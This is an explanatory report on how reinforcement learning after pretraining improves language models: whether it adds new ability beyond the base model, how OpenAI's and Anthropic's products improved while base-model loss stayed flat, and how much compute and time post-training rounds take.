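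A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts and see whether it can solve the same problems as the trained model. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero. With one attempt at each problem, average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

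In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base and RL-trained models, with up to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-weight base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could.

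Lucky guesses could produce such a result, because a model given enough attempts may reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school math problems it had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used sound reasoning. Luck is even less likely to explain the programming results, because passing a full set of tests by chance is nearly impossible.

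The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that RL had selected from reasoning the base model could already produce, though this analysis covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained by distillation on R1's outputs solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, presumably because those outputs contained knowledge that the base model lacked.

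On this evidence, RL can at best teach a model to solve on its first attempt the problems its base model can solve within several hundred attempts. If that limit exists, it still leaves a lot of room for improvement. With each of the six RL algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model's accuracy with one attempt was over 40 percentage points below the base model's accuracy with 256 attempts.

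The ceiling also depends on the number of attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's boundary as everything it can solve with unlimited attempts. But a language model gives every possible text some probability, as *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so by that definition RL could never expand the boundary. In practice, a model that goes from solving a problem once in a million attempts to solving it half the time has gained a new ability.

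### Longer and more varied training

In May 2025, NVIDIA researchers responded to Yue and colleagues with ProRL, a method for longer RL training on a wider range of tasks. They reported that a model trained with ProRL solved problems its base model could not solve even with many attempts. If this is right, the limit that Yue and colleagues found comes from short training runs rather than from RL itself.

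*Scaling Up RL*, which NVIDIA published two months later, describes this kind of training in detail. NVIDIA started with a model of 1.5 billion weights that had already learned from R1's outputs, and trained it on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. In long runs, the model can settle on a narrow set of answers, and groups of near-identical answers give little training signal. NVIDIA limited this with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Because the penalty eventually holds back useful changes as well, NVIDIA periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model being trained.

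In ProRL, single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These scores can't show whether the model solved problems its base model couldn't, since solving the same problems more reliably would raise them too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that ProRL's evidence for new ability comes from tasks on which the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles built from letters arranged in two dimensions. It also reports a more controlled experiment, in which RL in several stages raised the model's score to 100% on a family of synthetic problems that required an unfamiliar strategy.

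The difference between puzzles and mathematics may come from pretraining. Pretraining data includes a great deal of competition mathematics, so a base model can probably already produce most of the methods it needs. An unusual puzzle may have a simple solution that the model has rarely or never seen, which leaves more for RL to add. If so, the base model would limit RL's gains more in subjects that pretraining covered well than in new ones.

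### New evidence in 2026

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released RL models with the reasoning models they were trained from, giving each model eight attempts at every problem. Yang divided the change in single-attempt accuracy into finishing (answering before the token limit), reliability (answering correctly when it finishes) and reach (gains on problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus losses on problems the RL model got wrong in all eight).

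For 16 of the models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers. In this group, better reliability raised physics accuracy by 3.2 points on average, and finishing more answers raised it by 0.2 points. Across all 20 models, reach never added more than 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also examined 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and only five held up on resampling or close reading. In another sample, Yang found 26 steps that had determined whether an answer was right. The starting model had written every one of them in some other attempt, often without carrying it through.

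One of the 20 was ProRL v2, a successor to NVIDIA's model. On physics, its whole gain at its training limit came from finishing more attempts. That counts against the claim that longer training creates new ability, but the result depends on Yang's definition of a problem beyond the starting model, which is one where the starting model finishes all eight attempts and gets them all wrong. If unfinished attempts also count as failures, ProRL v2's gain on problems beyond the starting model rises to 6.7 points.

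Smaller studies mostly agree with Yue and colleagues that RL only draws out existing knowledge. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts, and the RL-trained version solved 19. The developers cancelled a longer run because of this result, although they had not tried ProRL's method. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (2026), RL rarely fixed a type of physics error that the base model had never avoided in 64 attempts, and neither more training nor a different reward changed that. Bangera and Gupta reach the same conclusion as Yue and colleagues in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), but their figures fit it less well. RL raised accuracy from 58.0% to 61.3% with one attempt and from 94.5% to 96.9% with 256, whereas Yue and colleagues found that RL lowered accuracy when models had many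 attempts.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for new ability. The researchers tracked problems that a 7-billion-weight mathematics model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number that it could previously solve, so the total fell. A comparison of totals, like the one Yue and colleagues made, would miss the gains.

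The losses come from continuing to train on problems that the model can already solve. A problem that it solves in one of 8 attempts will almost certainly be solved within 256, so more practice on it can't improve the 256-attempt score. The extra practice makes the model favour a few familiar solutions, which can make it less likely to try the approaches it needs for other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training questions, accuracy on two difficult benchmarks went from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

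Chen and colleagues then concentrated training on questions the model had got wrong in every attempt. The model learns nothing from these questions under ordinary GRPO, so the researchers gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 without subtracting the group's average. This makes the model's usual mistakes less likely and leaves more probability for other approaches. After this training, the model solved 19 of the 30 problems on the 2025 AIME within 256 attempts, up from 16, while with GRPO it solved only 14. On three other benchmarks, the gain at 256 attempts was 0.4 points or less.

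Three extra problems are weak evidence for new ability, particularly since a model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also reports three problems that a model solved only after training with a different objective. These results suggest that developers can avoid most of the losses and perhaps slightly expand the set of problems a model can solve. Any such gain is much smaller than R1-Zero's improvement from 15.6% to 77.9% on single attempts.

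Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest models compared by Yang and by Yue and colleagues have 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as DeepSeek-V3-Base. Leading companies also run RL on a much larger scale.

Greater reliability can also let a model do long tasks that it couldn't do before. Suppose a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail 256 times in a row. If RL raised its accuracy to 99% per step, it would succeed in 37% of attempts without having learned any new step. Because the long task gives almost no training signal at first, the developer would have to start with shorter tasks and rely on the improvement carrying over. It may not carry over, because *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reports that a model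 can learn a sound strategy on its training tasks and fall back on a brittle one when the tasks change.

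## How far did models improve while their base model stayed the same?

The leading companies have unintentionally tested post-training on a much larger scale than academic researchers have. From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's base models hardly got better at predicting text, while the products built on them improved greatly. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 with a capability score of 127, and o3 came out eleven months later with a score of 149, yet their base models predict unseen data about equally well, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica doesn't name the scale, but the scores fit the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 150.

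A rise of 22 points in eleven months works out to 24 points a year, four times the rate Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning. How much of the rise came from post-training depends on whether the base model really stayed the same and what else OpenAI changed.

### Measuring a base model on its own

Companies rarely disclose which base model a product uses. They can, however, measure a base model's quality separately from everything added later, using its pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, the loss is

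L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_t

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came at position t. If a model gave two tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. Its perplexity, e^L, is 2.83, so on average it was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better. As Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out, the figure doesn't depend on RL.

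On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal measurements of loss for base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Firms had previously kept such measurements secret. The loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, as the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) observes. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, released in 2026.

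GPT-4.5 makes the case for post-training stronger, because GPT-5 outscored it despite having a weaker base model.

### Before and after

The scores below come from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own announcements and allow one attempt at each problem.

| Change | Months between releases | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 4 | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 12% | 74% |
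| | | GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 51% | 77% |
| o1 to o3 | 7 | AIME 2024 | 74% | 92% |
| | | GPQA Diamond | 77% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking | 4 | SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 49% | 62% |
| | | AIME 2024 | 16% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 4 | AIME 2024 | 16% | 61% |

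The first step, from an ordinary chat model to a reasoning model, brought the largest gains. The second step, from o1 to o3, took far more compute and brought smaller gains in percentage points, partly because o1 had left less room for improvement. OpenAI (2025) increased both RL compute and the length of the model's reasoning about tenfold for o3, and found that performance was still rising.

o3 also did better than o1 at the same cost and speed, so longer thinking doesn't explain all of its advantage. Outside experts found that o3 made 20% fewer major errors than o1 on difficult real-world tasks. But OpenAI had also used RL to teach o3 when and how to use tools such as web search and a Python interpreter. The comparison therefore combines the effects of more RL, longer thinking and new tools, which OpenAI hasn't published separately.

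Extended thinking contributed more to Claude's improvement on some tasks than on others. Ho and Berg estimated that training and extended thinking contributed about equally to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement. On the AIME, however, the model scored only 7 points higher than its predecessor when it didn't use extended thinking, and extended thinking added another 38 points. In software repair, it gained 13 points without extended thinking.

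Anthropic hasn't confirmed that the two models share a base. Ho and Berg assumed they do, and the price per token stayed the same, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge cutoff is roughly half a year later than its predecessor's. The "before" model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, may also have already had some RL. A commenter on *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that it nearly matched o1 on software tasks, and that people had suspected RL was the reason. If so, the table understates how much RL has improved Claude's programming ability.

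Outsiders can be sure which base model was used only when the models are openly released. DeepSeek released both R1-Zero and its base model, but within weeks of each other, so they can't show how long a developer can keep improving the same base.

### Did OpenAI reuse one base model until GPT-5?

According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI's reasoning models and the first GPT-5 models all use a base model from the GPT-4o era. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this, so outsiders have had to rely on indirect evidence, mainly knowledge cut-offs, prices and, since November 2026, the published losses.

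A model's knowledge cut-off is the date at which its training data ends. OpenAI's developer documentation gives October 2023 for both GPT-4o and o1, as one would expect if they shared a base. It gives June 2024 for o3 and the end of September 2024 for GPT-5. These later dates don't rule out a shared base, because a developer can update an old base model by midtraining it on newer text. GPT-5's training data ended more than ten months before its release in August 2025. By contrast, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* gives a cut-off of April 2026 for a model available by September 2026.

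Prices are weaker evidence, because they depend on profit margins and on how efficiently a company runs its chips, as well as on the model's size. In June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's price from $40 to $8 per million output tokens without changing the model. When GPT-5 came out, it and GPT-4o both cost $10 per million output tokens, which suggests that the two models take a similar amount of compute to run.

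The losses fit SemiAnalysis's account but can't prove it. Two models with the same base should have about the same loss, and GPT-4o and o3 do. But GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 also have about the same loss, and nobody has suggested that they share a base. OpenAI could have pretrained a new model that predicted text no better than GPT-4o but was more efficient to run. That would have let OpenAI do more RL on the same chips, and some of the later gains would have depended on a new pretraining run.

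The losses do support the weaker claim that OpenAI's models improved a great deal for about a year and a half while the quality of its base models, as measured by loss, stayed nearly constant.

### Where progress sped up

If reasoning training caused these gains, progress across the industry should have accelerated when companies adopted it. In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for this acceleration on four measures: its capabilities index, METR's time horizon (the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with 50% success), an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a test of writing machine-learning code for unusual datasets. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure's early results and checked how well they predicted the later ones.

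On the first three measures, two straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher, and their scores rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit any single measure about as well, so the evidence for faster progress is stronger than the evidence for a sudden break. All three measures are weighted heavily towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and companies have concentrated their RL. Progress may have accelerated less in other subjects.

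WeirdML showed no acceleration, since a single straight line through all the models fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training hasn't focused on. The data also include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, which makes a change in speed hard to detect. Still, WeirdML is the measure closest to an AI researcher's work, so the lack of acceleration is a reason for caution about a feedback loop.

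Companies sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, separated the industry's best scores by company and found that the acceleration in 2024 was almost entirely OpenAI's. OpenAI's rate of progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's rate doubled about a year later, in late 2025. Because Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up, it then caught up and took the lead.

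This matters because METR attributes most of Anthropic's doubling to AI systems helping with research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate of the speed-up as 1.3 to 3 times. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale RL, which Anthropic adopted later than OpenAI, shouldn't explain Anthropic's doubling as it does OpenAI's. In 2024, coding agents weren't good enough for anyone to credit them with OpenAI's doubling.

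But Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, at least half a year before its progress sped up, so nostalgebraist's explanation only works if the scale of RL mattered more than its introduction. The two explanations could both be partly right, since coding agents could have helped Anthropic build the tasks and software that large-scale RL requires. METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's doubling is a one-time gain from a new method if nostalgebraist is right, but it may be the early stage of a feedback loop if METR is right.

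### Comparing models with equally good bases

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow a more direct estimate of progress outside pretraining. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the base-model losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He then fitted the equation

capability = a + b × (base model's loss) + c × (release date)

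The coefficient c measures how much better a newer model is than an older one when their base models predict text equally well. It was 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so improvements outside pretraining account for about 52% of that rate (interval 35% to 75%).

Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year is much lower than the 24 points a year between GPT-4o and o3. Every model in his sample was already a reasoning model, so his estimate leaves out the jump from the first reasoning training. It is probably the better guide to what developers can expect from further post-training after that jump.

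But the release date is a proxy for everything that changed over those eighteen months. As with other catch-up rates, some of the 6.9 points may come from training on the outputs of leading closed models, and so indirectly from those models' new base models. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would apply to closed models.

### The return of pretraining in 2026

OpenAI's base models started improving again with GPT-5.3. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's 13 published models in METR's analysis of 24 November, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. By the fitted lines, the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means that the probability a model gives to the correct token rises by about 17% on average (e^0.156 = 1.17). The loss fell by about 0.12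 between February and November 2026, compared with at most 0.09 from 2022 to February 2026.

The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation, that OpenAI was catching up. SemiAnalysis had reported that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems with large runs, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used chips it couldn't previously use for pretraining. gw estimates that five to six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2, long enough for another pretraining run of three to four months.

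Another possibility is that AI systems had begun to speed up pretraining research, as METR believes they have sped up research at Anthropic. Much of that research seems well suited to automation. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found that better data had made pretraining 12 times more efficient between 2019 and 2025, while better model designs and training methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. An AI agent can test a change to the data by training small models with and without it. However, these results come from small training runs of at most 10^19 operations, and Patel and Han expect careful selection of data to matter less for large models.

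If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly as the backlog runs out. If AI assistance is the main cause, the fast decline should continue or speed up as the assistants improve. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, but one more model isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

The acceleration may also be partly due to how it was measured. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of code from its own codebase. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that newer models have trained on more code, so they may have improved more on this test than at predicting text in general. Ivanov's data weaken this objection somewhat. Among open-weight models, losses on code, web pages and other text were closely correlated, and his main result barely changed with the type of text he used.

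OpenAI's chart may also understate the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, because the two models use different tokenizers, which split text into tokens. If GPT-4o's tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and OpenAI may not have corrected for this. The change of tokenizer wouldn't explain an acceleration in 2026, though.

Better prediction hasn't brought a similar acceleration in capability. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's index in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 thirteen months later, a gain of about 15 points a year. That is close to the industry's pace since late 2024 and slower than OpenAI's progress from GPT-4o to o3, when its models' prediction losses were flat. The index doesn't rise in proportion to the fall in loss, so loss falling seven times faster needn't make the index rise seven times faster. Pretraining alone also can't be credited with GPT-6 Astra's gains. In *GPT-6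 Astra*, OpenAI attributes the model to large investments in pretraining, RL and alignment.

### How long can one base model keep improving?

If SemiAnalysis is right and OpenAI kept the same base through GPT-5.2, that base supported new flagship models for 19 months, from May 2024 to December 2025. If OpenAI replaced it sooner with one of similar quality, the period is shorter. A more cautious estimate is the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, though this also assumes the two models share a base.

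The gains may have been shrinking by the end. The score on Epoch AI's index rose by only one point from o3 to GPT-5, which came four months later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 17 minutes, according to *The Autonomous Frontier*. A review of METR's work, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, puts o3's time horizon at nearly two hours, which would make the increase much smaller. But OpenAI may have aimed to make GPT-5 cheaper as well as more capable, so one small gain on one index is weak evidence that the base model had little room left for improvement.

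Pachocki says the methods added after pretraining mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates. If he is right, these methods can improve a given base model only so far, though how far is unclear. A base model from 2026, which predicts text much better than GPT-4o's did, may support a longer series of improvements. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. This is their judgement, and they don't have measurements to support it.

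The history is even less useful for determining which kind of post-training caused the improvement. Companies expanded RL, lengthened the models' reasoning, and added tools and newer training data at about the same time, so every trend reflects all of these changes together. The equal losses of GPT-4o and o3 don't help separate the effects of RL from those of better worked examples, because neither affects a loss measured at the end of pretraining. To separate the effects, a company would have to train several copies of one base model, adding RL to one, better examples to another and tools to a third, and then test them all with the same amount of reasoning.

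## How much compute and time does a round of post-training take?

Estimates of the cost of RL usually start with DeepSeek's R1, because DeepSeek has published more about how it trained R1 than most companies have about their reasoning models. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, basic arithmetic steps) and cost about $1 million. That is about 20% of the cost of pretraining DeepSeek-V3, which shares a base model with R1.

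The true figure is probably lower. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 H800 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pretraining. At $2 an hour, that would cost $200,000. Erdil assumed that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens during training, but R1-Zero generated only about 5.3 million answers. Even at 20,000 tokens each, that is 106 billion tokens. R1 had more RL than R1-Zero, though probably not twenty times as much.

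The share also depends on whether it is measured in chip-hours or operations. Chips spend much of an RL run generating text, which leaves most of their arithmetic capacity idle. Denain and Wu assume that RL uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed and pretraining uses 15% to 35%. At those rates, R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours come to between 0.6% and 2.4% of the operations in V3's pretraining. Companies pay for chip-hours, so the 3.75% figure is the better guide to cost.

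### From $10,000 to most of the budget

Even 3.75% was a large increase from DeepSeek-V3, which was released a month before R1. Post-training V3 took 5,000 of its 2.788 million total chip-hours, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and cost about $10,000. A year later, DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training its next major version, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). If that percentage is relative to the cost of V3's original pretraining, post-training grew more than fiftyfold in a year.

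Other companies scaled up post-training faster. When Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which RL took about as much compute as pretraining, as Ord notes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). In early 2026 Cursor, which makes a programming tool, released Composer 1.5, which used the same base model as the previous version but 20 times as much RL. Digital Applied reports that Composer 1.5's post-training took more compute than the base model's pretraining. For the later Composer 2.5, Cursor says 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL on an open base model.

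| Model | Released | Post-training compute, relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | over 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | early 2026 | over 100% |
| Composer 2.5 | 2026 | about 570%, if the other 15% is the base model's pretraining |

Cursor's figures probably include continued pretraining on code, so they overstate how much went to RL alone. They are also weak evidence about the leading companies, whose base models may be much more expensive than the one Cursor built on.

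Some good reasoning models needed very little RL. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning generated only about 460 million tokens during its RL, which took less than 0.01% as much compute as pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used 140,000 chip-hours, less than 1% of what Meta had used to train the original base model. But both models were first trained on reasoning generated by other companies' models, o3-mini in Microsoft's case and R1 in Nvidia's, and those companies had already done much of the RL.

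Companies pay for data as well as chips. Xu (许), in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (2026), reports that analysts at SemiAnalysis expected the leading companies to spend more than $10 billion on data in 2026, and said that a single high-quality software-engineering task for RL could cost over $10,000.

### When RL growth meets the compute limit

OpenAI increased RL compute tenfold from o1 to o3. Epoch AI puts the time this took at four months, counting from the release of the full version of o1 in December 2024 instead of the preview that September. At that rate, RL compute would grow a thousandfold a year, while the compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. RL can't use more compute than a company has for training, so Epoch AI argued in 2025 that growth in RL compute would have to slow to about the same rate, perhaps within a year.

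The time this takes depends on where RL starts. If RL uses a share s of the compute in the largest training runs, it catches up with them after

t = ln(1/s) / (ln(10)/4 − ln(4)/12) months

Erdil's estimate for R1 and a largest run of 10^26 operations give s = 0.6% and t of about 11 months. If s were 4%, t would be 7 months, and if s were 0.1%, t would be 15 months. The growth rate affects t more. The tenfold increase took seven months if counted from o1's preview, and that rate would raise t from 11 months to 24.

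Events roughly followed the faster schedule. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. By late 2026, post-training was taking 55% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute, according to estimates Lambert cites. Post-training compute would therefore less than double even if the two companies used all their chips for it. After that, it can grow only as fast as their stock of chips. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI.

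Epoch AI also thought that progress in reasoning models might slow once RL reached the limit. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no slowdown up to September 2026. But OpenAI had gone back to improving its base models by then, so the index can't show whether RL alone would have kept up the pace.

### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

While RL was still a small part of training, it was a cheap way to improve a model. Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers for GPT-4.5: $200 million for pretraining and $2 million for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training would help at least as much as tripling pretraining, and would cost an extra $4 million instead of $400 million. Alternatively, OpenAI could spend the same $2 million on post-training a model that cost only $20 million to pretrain, and match GPT-4.5 for about a tenth of the price. OpenAI probably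 made a choice like this with GPT-5.

OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by giving GPT-4.5 the same treatment, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. A larger model takes longer on each task, so every experiment is slower and more expensive, and OpenAI would have needed more good training tasks than it had. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were consistently beating OpenAI's at programming. A smaller model is also cheaper to serve to customers, although OpenAI could have saved that money by distilling a larger one.

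The comparison covers only the final training runs. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs made up between 10% and 23% of spending on R&D compute. For each dollar spent on a final run, a company spent three to nine dollars on the experiments and other work that came before it. AI systems doing the research would also need chips for those experiments.

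Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would reverse the trend, because RL would soon take up so much of the training budget that tripling it would nearly triple the whole budget. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-6's training compute, but it returned to larger investments in pretraining in 2026, which fits the prediction.

### What more RL compute buys

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to measure how a model improves as RL compute grows. In most of their experiments they trained a model with 8 billion weights on a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. They held back 1,000 of the problems and tested the model on these every 100 steps. The pass rate R followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

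R = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here R_0 is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B = 2, which is close to the fitted value for the paper's best method, the model has 90% of its possible gain at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times. Another tenfold increase in compute can add at most the last 1%.

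Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. This lets a developer judge a method without paying for a full run, which is useful because methods that look better early on can end up worse. The tests are still not cheap, since each of the longer comparisons took 16,000 hours, or $32,000 even at $2 an hour.

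The fix that raised the ceiling most was calculating the network's final layer with greater numerical precision, which lifted A from 0.52 to 0.61. Without it, the software that generates answers and the software that updates the weights calculate slightly different probabilities for each token, and RL is very sensitive to such errors. A better loss function (the formula that turns rewards into weight changes), larger batches, room for longer answers and a bigger model also raised the ceiling. Meta's Llama 4 Scout beat the 8-billion-weight model's result with a sixth of its RL compute.

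Other choices, such as the order of the training questions, how the advantages were scaled, and whether the model kept generating answers while its weights were being updated or alternated between the two, mostly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. The two groups aren't sharply separated, though. When Khatri and colleagues undid one choice at a time in their finished method, ScaleRL, most versions reached about the same ceiling, only more slowly. The precision fix made little difference to the small model under ScaleRL, but it helped the larger one, and it helped a lot with less robust loss functions.

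Each curve describes one model, one set of tasks and one method. Adding only chips moves the model along its curve, and the gains eventually shrink to almost nothing. AI researchers could raise the ceiling without new pretraining by finding a better method or better tasks, but these experiments don't show how many such improvements remain.

How to divide the compute is still an open question. Khatri and colleagues found that, for a batch of fixed size, it hardly mattered whether the model wrote 8 answers to each question or 32. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found that the best number of answers per question grows with the compute budget.

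### Ord's case that RL scales badly

Ord is far more pessimistic about adding compute. He measured the slopes of the charts that OpenAI published for o1 and o3, and reasoned as follows:

1. Raising a model's score on the AIME from 20% to 80% takes about 100 times more inference compute, or about 10,000 times more RL compute. RL therefore needs twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain.
2. By earlier estimates, 100 times more pretraining is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute.
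3. By the first step, 1,000 times more inference compute is worth about 1,000,000 times more RL.
4. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining, so an equally large step from RL alone would take a millionfold increase.

Companies could afford the early increases in RL compute because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once the two are equal, as xAI's chart suggests they were for Grok 4, the same increase raises the total 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute. In October 2025, Ord expected that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could each make one more tenfold increase cheaply, but no more after that.

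His explanation is that RL yields very little information per unit of compute. In pretraining, the model learns from every token. A sanity check in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* suggests that GPT-4 could store about 3 bits per training token. In RL, a model may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single right-or-wrong grade, which carries at most one bit. Pretraining on the same number of tokens could supply around 30,000 bits. The grade carries even less information when the result is predictable. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, a grade carries 0.08 bits on average.

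Critics pointed out that this doesn't explain the slopes. If RL always gathered a ten-thousandth as much information, then 100 times more compute would still bring 100 times more information, and RL would start lower but improve at the same rate. The slope changes only if the inefficiency gets worse as training goes on. Ord accepted this criticism and suggested a fix. R1-Zero's answers lengthened steadily during training, so each step took more compute than the one before, and 100 times more compute gave only about 10 times more steps. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, that halves the slope.

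One critic also guessed that matching 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL, far less than Ord's figure of a million. Another objection is that the number of bits is a poor measure of their value. By Ord's accounting, RL supplied perhaps a millionth of the information in o3's weights, yet it made the model much more capable than GPT-4o.

The charts are weak evidence because they cover only one kind of mathematics test, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart. Still, Ord agrees with Khatri and colleagues that adding compute to the same method brings diminishing gains. They disagree more about how much further performance can improve, since Ord's estimates don't account for a method that raises the performance ceiling.

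### How long a round takes

Ettinger and colleagues give the most complete public timetable. On a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, making the base model for the larger Olmo 3 took about 47 days and post-training took about 9. The nine days include running each stage several times with different settings. The whole project cost about $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Post-training would account for about $440,000 of that if it used the whole cluster. The 21 extra days of RL for Olmo 3.1 bring post-training to about 30 days, nearly two thirds of the time spent on the base model.

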